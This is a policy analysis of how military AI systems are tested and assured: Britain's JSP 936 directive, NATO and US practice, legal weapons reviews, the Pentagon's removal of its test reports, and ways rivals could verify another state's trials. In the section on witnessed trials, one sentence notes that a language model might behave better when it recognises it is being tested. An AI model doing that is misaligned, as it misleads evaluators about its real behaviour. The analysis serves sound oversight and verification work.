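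| Question | NATO | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the operating envelope? | Nobody is named, but each application must have a well-defined use | The project team, in its requirements |
| Who tests? | Members, with planned help from DIANA's test centres | The developer, then a separate verification team |
| Who approves? | Each member, under its own procedures | Officials whose seniority depends on the remaining risk |
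| What happens after a change? | Testing continues, but nothing specific triggers a retest | Teams monitor the system and retest old and new behaviour |

The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice, and some of the best safeguards are only recommended.

The ministry calls the operating envelope the "operational design domain". A project's requirements must describe the context in which the AI will operate, including how the training and test data are distributed. The drone's team would have to record what share of the pictures shows snow and what share shows dry ground. If a unit also had separate results for each condition, it could reweight them to match the conditions on its own front.

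The team must also explain the context to operators and to the "risk owner", the person responsible for accepting the system's risks. It must limit where or when the system operates, or what it does. For example, it could restrict the detector to daylight, or to flights over a district whose roads and vehicles the team has studied.

When the armed forces buy a robot or autonomous vehicle designed for civilians, the team must identify the difference between civilian and military conditions, which the ministry calls the "military delta", and test how much it reduces performance. A delivery drone that follows streets by satellite navigation may work perfectly in a peaceful city, but in war it would face smoke, damaged streets, jamming and enemy attempts to make it crash.

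A system can also make mistakes well within its envelope, so the directive requires teams to show how the AI performs across the envelope, including at the boundaries and in realistic unusual cases. They must also show that it behaves safely on inputs from outside the envelope, which NATO's reliability principle does not explicitly require. If snow is outside the drone's envelope, testers still have to fly it over snow. The detector might pass if it warned the soldier and removed its boxes, but it would fail if it kept drawing them with the same apparent confidence.

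### British test data and targets

Britain divides data into three sets, while the American manual divides it into four. British developers use "test data" to decide when they have trained a model enough, which is roughly how Americans use validation data. A separate team uses "verification data" to check the model independently, making it the closest British equivalent of the American independent test dataset. British and American officers who agree to exchange "test data" may therefore mean different datasets.

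Data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Completeness means covering the range of inputs in realistic proportions, while balance may mean including rare cases more often than they occur in reality, so the two aims can conflict. If one vehicle in 500 is an ambulance, a realistic set of 1,000 vehicles contains about two ambulances, too few to estimate how often a detector mislabels them. A balanced set might contain 100, but the detector's overall score on that set would not reflect its performance on an ordinary road. Testers can use the balanced set to measure the error rate on ambulances, then reweight the results to match realistic proportions and estimate the overall score.

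If a team splits one collection into training, test and verification data, each part should have the same characteristics as the whole. Good results on the verification part then show only that the detector can handle more pictures of the same kind. The ministry therefore recommends collecting verification data separately "where possible", with unusual cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the envelope. For the drone, this could mean new flights over a different range in January. But the recommendation is not compulsory, so a contractor may skip those flights and split up its summer photographs, provided it still meets the requirement to demonstrate performance across the envelope.

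The directive requires each project to define its own performance targets and show that it meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the consequences of failure. It sets no minimum recall or number of trials. It only recommends that projects support their claim to have tested enough, for instance by measuring how much of the envelope the tests covered. A team might therefore report that the drone met its performance target without explaining why 200 trials were sufficient.

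When AI replaces people or older equipment, a team can aim for performance "globally at least equivalent" to that of whatever is being replaced. This is a sensible starting point, because soldiers already accept the human analyst's errors. But if "globally" means averaged over all conditions, the comparison can hide a serious weakness. Suppose analysts find 90 per cent of vehicles in both desert and snow. In a test where nine vehicles in ten are in desert, the detector finds 91.5 per cent and passes. On the northern front, it would find 67 per cent, while the analysts would still find 90.

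The comparison also takes many trials. Suppose a detector and the analysts both have a recall of 90 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the detector's recall is no more than 5 percentage points lower, testers would need about 450 vehicles for the detector and another 450 for the analysts. Testing both on the same pictures could reduce the number if they tend to miss the same vehicles.

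*Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), advises testers to try to make a system misbehave. It says that if they find no evidence against the system, they probably have not looked hard enough. A team with 300 faultless trials could respond by testing dusk, netting and snow together before writing its report.

### Who tests and who approves in Britain

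The directive separates the developers from the verification team but does not name a body as independent as the Pentagon test office. Representative users must also take part in testing. Contractors do some of the practical work, and the defence company QinetiQ provides range services to the ministry under a long-term agreement.

Approval depends on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Teams rate it by combining its likelihood and impact.

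| Remaining ethical risk | Who considers approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent under secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or other organisation that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |

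Unlike Directive 3000.09, the British rules cover unarmed reconnaissance drones, which get a risk rating like any other AI within the scope of JSP 936. A personnel system that could ruin careers might in principle be rated a higher risk than a weapon with tight limits. This approach can identify dangerous software that is not a weapon, but it depends on somebody rating the risk correctly.

The rating assumes that the safeguards work as intended, but tests of AI are often meant to find out whether they do. Suppose the armed drone tries to attack 100 civilian vehicles over a long campaign, and its main safeguard is a soldier who can stop it. A soldier who stops 90 of the attacks leaves 10 mistakes, while a tired soldier who stops only 20 leaves 80. A team that assumes the soldier will stop 90 could give the drone a lower rating and keep the decision within its own service before any trial has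 measured how soldiers behave. A project can avoid this by rating the risk again after the user trials and sending the decision to a higher authority if the result is worse than expected.

AI with "kinetic effects", such as a weapon that strikes targets, is supposed to receive special attention. But the sentence that refers such projects to the ministry's AI and autonomy policy unit may apply to all of them, or only to those whose risk already warrants attention at the top of the department. The method for rating risk is also not public. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a military AI ethics tool made with Dstl, lists the risk assessment toolkit in the directive's second part as unavailable to the public.

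Each large organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that it has suitable procedures and reports on them every year. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) makes clear that these officers do not develop, test or certify systems. Richard and colleagues note that an authority outside the test organisation typically decides whether to field a system, and that this authority must also weigh cost, schedule and military need. In Britain, too, a test team can report that a drone performs badly in snow, and somebody else can still decide that a unit needs it.

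Before British forces use foreign AI or data, the senior officer must also be satisfied that it meets British policy and must have a statement of assurance. A NATO badge could supply some of the evidence, but the officer would still have to decide. The duty is weaker when Britain shares its own AI with an ally. The officer "should" then check, as far as possible, that the ally will use it in line with British policy.

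Secrecy can hinder both. A model trained on secret pictures must be classified at least as highly as the pictures, and may need a higher classification if the combined data reveal more than any single picture. An ally without the right clearance could then receive the drone's reports but not the model, which it would need for testing. Contracts and foreign export controls can create a similar problem for Britain. The directive recommends checking that they leave the ministry free to maintain, modify and upgrade both the model and its training data.

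### Changes after fielding

British teams must monitor the environment and the AI's performance once a system is in use. They decide how often, since the directive requires only an "appropriate" rate. For the drone, a daily check of the share of snow pictures might be enough in a stable winter, but not in a week when the enemy changes its camouflage.

When developers update a model, they must test its old abilities as well as its new ones. The directive warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses something it could do before. The team must also show that performance is still satisfactory after a substantial change to the hardware that runs the model, such as a new processor. If the team tested on something other than the final system, it must analyse and address the differences. An annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* also warns of this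 risk more generally, noting that developers build models in test environments isolated from the real world. The agency, which is part of the European Union, not NATO, proposes a ten-step process for establishing whether an AI system is trustworthy.

A British system that behaves outside acceptable limits in operation must be taken out of use until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it. The American manual does not prescribe a response to an alert. The British rule protects people from a system that has started to fail, but the harm from losing the system depends on the situation. A unit can do without a faulty planning tool for a week, but if its only anti-drone weapon develops a fault during an attack, following the rule may be more dangerous than breaking it. Commanders would be wise to decide in advance what "acceptable" means in an emergency.

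The UK Ministry of Defence also thinks that its traditional way of testing will not be adequate for AI. Its *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated on 30 January 2026, gives several reasons. Realistic trials of highly connected systems are neither practical nor affordable within the UK. British ranges cannot easily reproduce the jamming and crowded radio spectrum of a modern war, and live tests cannot usefully represent an enemy's most advanced equipment. Trials also often have too few aircraft, ships or vehicles to be realistic.

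The ministry proposes combining simulation, range trials, and field testing during training, exercises and operations. The ranges are often cut off from the ministry's other networks and lack the equipment to record and share data easily. Better links would give testers more live results to check their simulations against. The ministry considers field testing underused and wants mobile test equipment that can go with a unit. This equipment could independently record where the vehicles were, so that analysts could count the ones the detector missed.

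The ministry expects some systems to need updates within minutes or hours. That is difficult to reconcile with its 2024 directive, which requires projects to involve users in testing software updates and retrained AI. Nobody can gather a group of soldiers, brief them and watch them use a new detector every hour. The ministry could use automated tests to approve small changes and have soldiers try the accumulated result every few weeks. It would then have to define what counts as a small change to a learned model, which is hard.

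Testers may also find it harder to stay independent. The ministry wants to move "from testing performance to coaching it", so that testers help improve a system throughout its life. Engineers would learn about faults sooner, but a tester who has spent six months helping to fix the detector may be reluctant to fail it, and will know which pictures it handles well. The directive's separate verification team can prevent this if it includes none of the coaches and uses data they have never seen.

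Large trials need the same care. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes an exercise whose data will help develop and validate AI algorithms. Collecting data for both purposes at once saves money, since ships and aircraft are expensive to bring together. But the training and validation pictures may then come from the same days and stretch of sea, unless the ministry sets aside some days or locations before development starts.

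### What Britain has put into practice

The ministry presented its directive as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. A team that cannot meet a requirement should understand the resulting risk and plan how to comply later. It can also adapt the rules if it assesses and manages the additional risk. This flexibility is realistic for a fast-changing technology, but it means that the requirement that teams "must" test across the envelope is not evidence that every British system has passed such a test. However, the ministry must not adopt an AI system when there is too much uncertainty about whether it will behave acceptably.

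A year later, the ministry said its implementation was at a "formative stage". Seventeen of its organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, had nominated senior officers for AI, and more than half of its organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. In their statements, all the officers identified a shortage of suitably qualified people as the most significant challenge. The organisations also reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms. The report is based on the organisations' own accounts of themselves and gives no test results for any system. Its account of a skills shortage is more credible than its praise for early progress, because the organisations had little to gain from exaggerating their weaknesses.

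Cockburn and Farrow reviewed the requirements of the UK's JSP 936 directive in June 2026 and identified eight areas that are hard to put into practice. One is deciding whether the evidence and argument for a system are adequate, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. A team may have thousands of test results and still not know whether they justify sending a drone to a new front.

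The ministry's Defence AI Centre published more practical guidance in 2026, according to Whittaker in *AI and Defence*. The guidance is a handbook with templates, checklists and a map of who should provide which evidence. It includes short "model cards", which record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and "system cards", which cover the larger system around it. For the drone, the model card might record a recall of 60 per cent in snow, and the system card would add that the radio link blurs the video. The handbook's legal and ethical material was unfinished when Whittaker described it.

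Since April 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence has been able to buy software, AI and off-the-shelf products through a three-month fast track, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. The ministry previously took an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million. But three months is too short to test a detector in both summer and winter. Unless a supplier already has results from both seasons, the ministry will have to do more of the testing after signing the contract, and it will need terms that let it withhold payment or demand changes if the winter results are poor.

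Britain has not yet settled who will provide this testing in the long run. *Defence Test and Evaluation Service Future (DTES)(F)* (2026), a procurement notice dated 8 January from Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's purchasing organisation, describes a programme that is still reviewing how to deliver future testing.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Many countries must also review whether new weapons are legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain, China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of its weapons under its own rules.

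Lawyers could assess most older weapons largely from a description of what they do. A bullet, for example, has the same effect on the body in any country. For an armed drone that picks its own targets, lawyers also need to know how often it picks the wrong ones, because the protocol bans attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

Suppose testers find that the armed drone attacks 95 per cent of the tanks it sees and 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles. In a valley with 10 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, it would make about 9.5 correct attacks and 2 mistaken ones, so about 17 per cent of its attacks would be on civilian vehicles. Near a town with the same 10 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it would make 20 mistaken attacks, or about 68 per cent of the total. The drone's error rates are the same in both places, so a lawyer who saw only its recall of 95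 per cent could not tell the two cases apart.

Test evidence for a legal review therefore has to include the weapon's mistakes about civilian objects, broken down by condition, and an estimate of how many of these objects will be present. It should also show how the weapon behaves outside its envelope and whether an operator can stop an attack in time. The British directive requires teams to analyse how they divide tasks between people and AI, partly to support legal reviews. Teams must also tell the people concerned about any controls needed to keep use lawful.

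The words "in some or all circumstances" let reviewers approve a weapon with restrictions. They might approve the drone for empty valleys but not near towns. The restriction protects civilians only if commanders know about it and the drone can determine its location. Even within a permitted area, a commander still has to judge each attack, because reviewers cannot foresee that refugees will enter the valley on a particular day.

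Article 36 does not specify whether retraining turns an approved weapon into a new one. Repeating a full legal review after every weekly update would be unworkable, but a retrained detector may make new mistakes. A state could limit the work by agreeing with its lawyers in advance that certain results, such as mistaken attacks rising above a stated rate, will reopen the review.

The article also does not require a state to publish its review or the test data behind it. The absence of a public Chinese or Russian review of an AI weapon is therefore not evidence that no review took place. But the two states' treaty obligation is only weak evidence that anyone reviewed such a weapon or first tested it in realistic conditions.

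## What a rival can learn from another state's testing

A state can keep its test results secret, so a rival government has to infer them from documents, satellite pictures, captured equipment and what happens in battle. If the Army sends its armed drone to a tense border, the rival may want to learn how to defeat it, and also to be reassured that it won't attack the wrong vehicle and start a war.

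| Source | Is there a test process? | Which conditions did testers try? | How well did the system do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Yes, on paper | No | No |
| Test reports | Yes | Often in part | Often in part |
| Budget and contract papers | Sometimes | Hints | No |
| Watching test ranges | Yes, for live trials | Some of them | Rarely |
| Captured equipment | No | No | Yes, for that version |
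| Combat use | No | No | Roughly |

### Rules, reports and budgets

Published rules are the easiest information to get. A rival can learn from the Department of Defense manual that American testers are supposed to hide some test data from the contractor and try to fool the system. But the manual sets no numerical standards, so the rival can't work out from it how demanding the drone's tests were. The rival also can't tell from the manual whether anyone followed it.

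Reports on particular weapons are more useful because they may describe the conditions of a trial and the faults that testers found. A rival would learn little about the drone from an overall recall of 91.5 per cent, but it would learn to move its tanks in snow if the report gave separate figures of 95 per cent in desert and 60 per cent in snow.

A rival can learn something even from a list of programs. The Pentagon test office's oversight list shows which weapons' operational tests the office reviews and for which weapons it reviews only live-fire tests. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* found several prominent programs in the live-fire-only group on the list dated 31 July 2025. A rival could infer that the office was not checking whether ordinary units could use those weapons well, but not that the units would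 use them badly.

The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) lists research spending by service and has separate pages for operational testing. A rival can see which budgets are growing but not how many trials they fund, since the same sum might pay for one live exercise or thousands of simulated flights. Contracts sometimes reveal more. If the Army bought 10,000 labelled winter photographs, a rival could guess that one of its detectors had trouble with snow. That guess would be out of date once the contractor had retrained the detector on the photographs.

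### Ranges, captured equipment and combat

A rival with satellites can photograph a test range and identify the target vehicles, the decoys and the season. Suppose testers fly a drone on 200 days a year, five of them over snow, and the rival gets usable pictures on 20 of those 200 days, chosen at random. The rival has a 59 per cent chance of missing all five snow days, so failing to see a test over snow is weak evidence that none took place. The pictures also rarely show how well the drone's detector did, because the boxes it draws around targets appear only on a soldier's screen.

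A rival that watched only test ranges could miss much of the evidence behind a decision to field a weapon, because simulated trials leave nothing to photograph. In its report for 2025, DOT&E called live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" and described simulation as a way to test more of them.

New American facilities could make it easier for a rival to watch American tests. One draft from the House Armed Services Committee would require test and training corridors for small drones. Another would set up a central repository of places where the military could test, including sites that universities and companies own. If the Pentagon published either set of locations, a rival would know better where to point its satellites.

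A rival that captures a working drone can measure how well its detector performs without seeing a test report. For example, it can show the detector 1,000 pictures of its own tanks in snow and measure the recall to within about 3 percentage points. Its estimate may even be better than the Army's, because it can photograph its own tanks under its own camouflage as often as it likes. But it won't find out which trials the Army ran, and the units at the front may already have a newer version of the detector. With other captured drones, the rival may be unable to run the detector because the crash destroyed the memory or the Army encrypted it.

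In combat, the rival has an advantage over the Army's analysts because it knows where its vehicles were. The analysts have to search thousands of pictures for vehicles that the detector missed, while the rival can count the ones that nobody attacked. But that count can mislead it. Suppose 100 vehicles drive beneath the drone. The detector finds 60, the soldier reports 50, and the artillery has enough shells to fire at 30. The rival sees 30 attacks and may conclude that the detector misses 70 per cent of vehicles, when it misses 40 per cent. A commander who relies on the higher figure will lose more vehicles than expected once the artillery gets more shells.

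### Why reassurance can help an attacker

Suppose the Army publishes its plan of 11 trials that covered every pair of conditions, to reassure a rival. The rival can't choose the drone's height or camera angle, but it can choose the ground, the light, and whether to park, move or cover its vehicles. Those three conditions have 27 combinations, and the plan includes 11 of them. The rival would learn which 16 the Army didn't try, such as vehicles under netting in snow at dusk.

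The detector may work well in most of those 16 untested combinations. Suppose it fails in two of them and in none of the tested ones. A rival trying combinations at random would need about nine attempts, on average, to find a failure without the plan, and about six with it. The plan shortens the search but doesn't identify the failures. Results for each condition are more dangerous, because the rival could read about the weakness in snow without making any attempts.

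The Army could publish only the number of trials. This would help an attacker much less, but it would also reassure the rival much less, since 300 faultless trials in a summer desert are weak evidence of how the drone would perform on a winter front. A rival could also exploit safety results. If the Army announced that the drone had never mistaken an ambulance for a military vehicle, a rival willing to break the laws of war could paint its missile trucks to look like ambulances.

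Delaying publication reduces the danger in some cases. Once the contractor has retrained the detector, its old recall in snow is of little use to an enemy, and the Army could publish the figure fairly safely. But a weakness in a radar or an airframe can last for decades, so an old report describing it may still be sensitive.

### The removal of the annual reports

On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon test office removed the links to about 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its website. Amy Henninger, the office's director, ordered the removal, according to Babel, a Ukrainian news outlet that summarised Bloomberg's story. The reports had been one of the main public sources on faults in major weapons.

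The department said adversaries could use AI and other tools to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* An official said the office had moved the reports to a secure network. Readers now need a Common Access Card, a military identity card that requires an FBI background check.

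A rival could, in principle, learn from one year's report that a radar struggles with small targets, from another that its crews lack spare parts, and from a budget paper that the repair has no money until 2028. Together, these would show how to attack the radar and how long the chance would last. AI makes this search much faster, but any large intelligence service could have done it without AI years ago. If every report were as long as the latest, whose appendix starts on page 347, the collection would have nearly 8,700 pages. At two minutes a page, one analyst could read it in about 290 hours, or seven weeks of work.

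The removal also left many of the files in place. On 17 August the reports and oversight lists were still on the same website for anyone who knew the address or could find it with a search engine, according to POGO, which has archived copies. The official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not deny that the old addresses worked. According to a Department of Defense page of links, the Defense Technical Information Center keeps the reports too. Telyashev (2026), in *Пентагон удалил рассекреченные данные о военных испытаниях за 25 лет*, reported the removal on a Russian state broadcaster's website on 5 August. A foreign analyst who had not already saved the reports therefore had at least 12 days after that to download them.

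Other DOT&E material also became harder to find, not only the annual reports. In July, the office's *Publications* page still offered a public oversight list and an AI publication it had produced with CDAO and others. By 12 August, the site's menu, as shown on its *Legislation* page, had no entries for annual reports, guidance or publications. The current oversight list now requires a card as well.

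### The objections and the law

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on their chambers' armed services committees, wrote to Hegseth on 12 August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They argued that public reports help get critical faults fixed before they hurt or kill service members. They asked what analysis had led to the reports' removal, demanded that the department restore them immediately, and requested a reply by 26 August. No reply or reversal appears to have become public by early December.

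Some critics suspect that the Pentagon wants to avoid embarrassment. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Terrill it was "suspicious" that officials had gutted the office before proposing a huge increase in military spending. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but in July the Pentagon also blocked the release of another critical report, GAO's yearly review of the F-35 fighter, saying it contained controlled unclassified information. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) reports that this had not happened to any GAO acquisition review in two decades.

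Tom Christie, who ran the test office from 2001 to 2005, summed up the reasoning for taking its reports offline on an earlier occasion as "why advertise that our weapons don't work", according to the Center for Public Integrity. An official could say that to justify hiding weaknesses from an enemy or from taxpayers, and the same report could both help an enemy and embarrass the Pentagon. Christie wanted the reports back online and pointed out that the office could put anything too sensitive in a classified version.

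POGO argues that the latest removal appears to break federal law, but its case is less clear than it sounds because the relevant provision, Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, doesn't mention a public website. The section requires the director to report to Congress every year. If that report is classified or controlled, the director must also submit a version that is unclassified and free of dissemination controls. Congress added the words about controlled information in 2022. Breaking Defense reported that the office, under Hegseth's predecessor Lloyd Austin, had moved many performance details into a controlled version that only officials and lawmakers could read.

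Section 122a requires the secretary, as far as practicable, to post reports that the law requires for Congress on a public website. But it exempts any report containing information that the secretary decides to withhold "in the interest of national security", an exception that POGO's argument leaves out. The exception covers more than classified information, so it could apply even though the reports were unclassified. But the decision belongs to the secretary, and the order reportedly came from Henninger, so the department would probably have to show that Hegseth had made the decision or properly delegated it.

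The official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not say whether future reports would appear only on the secure network. Even if they do, Congress must get a version without dissemination controls, which a member could presumably publish.

Earlier attempts to withdraw test information had limited success. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the office took its reports offline but still gave journalists paper copies. It later put every report from 1999 to 2009 online, according to Inside Defense's *DOT&E And The Internet*. When the Pentagon withdrew an inspector general's report on security flaws in a missile-defence network, a trade magazine posted its own copy, according to Nextgov's *DOD removes missile defense system report from Web site* (2006). In May 2026 a civilian agency, the Commerce Department, also removed details of its agreements to test AI models from Google, xAI and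 Microsoft, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

### What a rival loses about AI

The 2025 annual report's introduction contains little that would help anyone attack an AI system. It gives no recall figure, number of trials or tested condition for any such system. Carroll Quade, who was then performing the director's duties, wrote that testers must keep up with technologies including autonomy and AI. He also called for better facilities to imitate enemy systems that use AI, and for more attention to the workload and frustration of people who operate AI-heavy systems.

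Its most revealing passage concerns gaps in test facilities and methods that "prevent adequate weapon performance validation" against emerging threats. A rival could infer that some American weapons have never been tested against a realistic AI-equipped enemy, but not which ones or how they would fail.

The program chapters give details about particular weapons. None of the 28 Army chapters or the 10 department-wide ones has AI in its title, and none is devoted to Project Maven. Chapters on other systems may still discuss software that learns. The chapter on the Army's Air Launched Effects, a future uncrewed aircraft, is at most two pages long, compared with seven for the F-35, so it has little room for results under many different conditions. If the removal had worked, a rival would probably have lost much less information about American AI than about American aircraft, radars and missiles.

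Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already become so weak that readers could no longer use them to tell good weapons from bad. If so, hiding them protects less than the Pentagon suggests, and the public loses less than it would have 15 years ago. American voters and journalists still lose more than a major power does, because it can use satellites, spies and captured equipment instead.

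### Silence and published doctrine

The United States publishes more about its military testing than its rivals do, so they can learn more from its tests than it can from theirs. The difference also distorts comparisons. Outsiders know about Patriot's errors in 2003 because British and American investigators published them. If two armies have detectors that miss 40 per cent of vehicles in snow and only one army reports it, the other army's detector will look better. If the reporting army's government believes the comparison, it may rush its own AI into service to catch up with a rival that is not ahead.

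How much an outsider can infer from finding no published test depends on how often the state publishes its tests. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that an army has tested its detector in snow, but can find no published test. If that army normally publishes 90 per cent of its tests, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. If it publishes only 10 per cent, the chance falls only to 47 per cent, so the analyst has learned almost nothing. As the Pentagon publishes less, outsiders can likewise infer less from finding no published American test. That makes it harder for an enemy to find gaps in American testing, but also harder for the United States to reassure anyone that a dangerous system has been properly tested.

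Openness about testing has benefits that partly offset the harm from what rivals learn. Outside reviewers can find faults, and allies can judge a weapon before they buy it. A secretive state may test its armed drones just as carefully, but it will struggle to convince a worried neighbour of that during a crisis.

A state's published doctrine is only weak evidence of what its forces do. The law requires the Pentagon test office's annual report by 31 January, but the 2025 report is dated March 2026. A more serious example is the middle tier of acquisition, a fast purchasing route that some of the office's staff feared the services could use to avoid operational tests. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier projects were on the office's oversight list, according to the GAO figures in Warren and Norcross's letter. The services may have tested the rest well themselves, but a rival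 that read about the office's powers and assumed it was overseeing every project would be wrong about most of them.

Testing can also be stricter than the rules require. The Department of Defense manual excludes generative AI, but a cautious program manager might still test a language model for months. A rival that assumed from the exclusion that nobody had tested the model would underestimate it. A state could also publish demanding rules to reassure its rivals while secretly exempting the weapons that worry them most.

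A state's testing rules are more convincing when it visibly commits money and staff to them. Satellite images showing 200 testers arriving at a snowy range every January would be better evidence of winter testing than a paragraph requiring it. A rival that read only the American manual would have noticed no change between the end of 2024 and early 2026, even though in that time Hegseth cut about three-quarters of the Pentagon test office's authorised civilian posts, which GAO found had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests.

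## What a rival could confirm about another state's testing

Suppose the Army announces that its armed drone has completed 300 trials without attacking a civilian vehicle. A rival would have to confirm five claims before relying on this record. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to confirm.

| Claim | What would help confirm it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The Army has a test process | Published rules, testers and ranges | The process may have skipped this drone |
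| The trials took place | Satellite pictures or invited observers | The flights may have been training, not tests |
| The result is as stated | Original recordings of every trial | The Army may have left out failed trials |
| The drone at the border is the one tested | A way to compare the two copies of its software | The contractor may have retrained the detector since |
| Conditions at the border match the trials | A full description of the trials | Snow, refugees or new decoys may arrive next week |

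A rival that is 90 per cent sure of each claim, assuming the ones above it are true, is only 59 per cent sure that all five are true. The Pentagon removed its annual test reports, which made American trials and results harder to confirm, but even a complete report would not settle the last two claims.

Proving technically that the fielded model is the one that was tested would probably require hardware that both sides trust, and the proof would no longer hold after the next update. The rival is better placed to judge whether the test conditions match the field, because it knows which vehicles and decoys it will send to the border. But it would need to know exactly what the Army tested, which the Army has good reason to hide.

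### How much a pass should persuade

Even a truthful report of a pass may be weak evidence. Suppose the rival thinks the drone has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, where "safe" means that it hardly ever attacks civilian vehicles. The Army chooses the test conditions, and under those conditions 95 per cent of safe drones pass, but so do 70 per cent of unsafe ones. Out of 100 safe drones and 100 unsafe ones, 165 would pass, and 95 of those would be safe. A reported pass should therefore raise the rival's estimate from 50 per cent to only about 58 per cent.

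An independent tester who chose harder conditions might pass 90 per cent of safe drones and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. If 100 of each were tested, 110 would pass, and 90 of those, or about 82 per cent, would be safe.

| Who chose the conditions | Safe drones that pass | Unsafe drones that pass | Belief after a pass, starting from 50% | Belief after a pass, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
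| The Army | 95% | 70% | 58% | 13% |
| An independent tester | 90% | 20% | 82% | 33% |

The independent test is more credible to the rival, but it also fails more safe drones. Five passes on the Army's own test would persuade the rival as much as one pass on the independent test, but only if the five tests have unrelated blind spots. If all five took place on the same range in summer, the fifth would add almost no evidence.

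The rival also has to allow for dishonest reporting. If it thinks the Army would announce half of its failures as passes, then even under the harder conditions 95 per cent of safe drones and 60 per cent of unsafe ones would get a reported pass, and the rival's confidence that the drone is safe would rise only to 61 per cent. If the rival trusts the report but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the contractor has since replaced the tested model with one the rival knows nothing about, its confidence should be about 72 per cent instead of 82.

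### Witnessed trials

The simplest way to show that a trial took place is to let the rival watch. The two sides would agree on a pass mark and put tanks and civilian trucks on a range. The drone being tested would fly over them with a camera in place of its missile, and observers would count how often it tried to attack each kind of vehicle.

The Army could cheat by hiding transmitters on the tanks, steering the drone remotely or flying a version made more cautious for the test. It could also rehearse in private and invite observers only to conditions in which the drone does well. Observers could make this harder by bringing their own vehicles, monitoring radio signals and drawing the conditions by lot on the morning of the test. Suppose there are 243 combinations of conditions, as in the Army's test plan, and the drone always fails in 24 of them. The Army could avoid every failure if it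 picked 20 combinations itself, but observers who drew 20 at random would have an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one. They may have to wait for the weather they draw, such as snow if the test is in July.

Watching a test would also reveal how the drone searches, how close it flies before it detects a tank, and how long it takes to attack. If the system were a language model, observers would also have to worry that it behaves better when it recognises a test.

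### A jointly built test set

The two sides could instead test the detector on stored pictures. Each side might contribute 500 that the other would not see beforehand, and observers would watch the Army run the detector on all 1,000. The rival could include pictures of the cases that worry it most, such as its own buses and farm trucks on the roads near the border.

The exchange would give the Army 500 labelled pictures of the rival's vehicles, which it could use for training. The rival would learn which pictures fooled the detector. The Army could limit this by reporting only a pass or a fail for the whole set, but the rival could still combine the results of several tests. Suppose the rival suspects 32 weaknesses, exactly one of which is real. It could fill a set with pictures of 16 of them, use the result to tell which half contains the real one, and then split that half in the same way.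 Five tests would be enough to find the weakness.

The Army might also run a model that labels every vehicle as civilian. Such a model would never attack a bus, so it would pass any test that counted only mistaken attacks. To rule this out, the rival needs some evidence that the model can find tanks, but how well it finds them is what the Army most wants to hide. The two sides could compromise on a low minimum, such as finding half the tanks on open ground at noon. That would exclude a useless model without showing how the real one performs in snow.

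Testing on pictures can't show how the whole drone behaves, and the rival could submit unfair ones, such as a tank disguised as a bus. The two sides would need a rule for rejecting unfair pictures, and probably a referee.

### A sealed test set

The Army can keep a test set secret before a test and still prove later that it did not change the set after seeing the results. It does this with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody can work backwards from the string to the file or find a second file that produces the same string.

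Before the trial, the testers put the pictures, the correct labels and the pass mark into one file. They add a long random number so that the rival cannot check guesses about the contents against the file's hash. They publish the hash, run the trial and announce the result. Later they give the file to an inspector, who recalculates the hash. If it matches the published one, the file existed in that form before the trial.

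A matching hash doesn't show that the pictures were a fair test, that the contractor had never seen them, or that the drone got the announced score. The Army could also publish hashes for 20 test sets and reveal only the set on which the drone did best. Both sides could prevent this by keeping a numbered list of hashes and agreeing that the Army must account for every entry.

### Inspecting data that must stay secret

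Showing a rival's inspector the test file is risky if it holds the independent test dataset, which American testers hide even from the contractor. The Department of Defense manual requires this dataset to use existing scenarios and gives defence planning scenarios as an example, so the inspector could learn which wars the Pentagon is preparing for. The out-of-distribution examples would also reveal any unexpected conditions the testers had failed to consider.

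The testers could reduce the damage by publishing a separate hash for each of 1,000 pictures and letting the inspector choose 50 to open. If the Army had padded the set with 100 blank or duplicated pictures, the inspector would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. The other 950 pictures would stay secret, but the testers would have to stop using the 50 opened ones, so 20 such inspections would use up the set. A small sample also shows much less about whether the set covers the right conditions, since fog may be missing from the 50 pictures but present in the rest.

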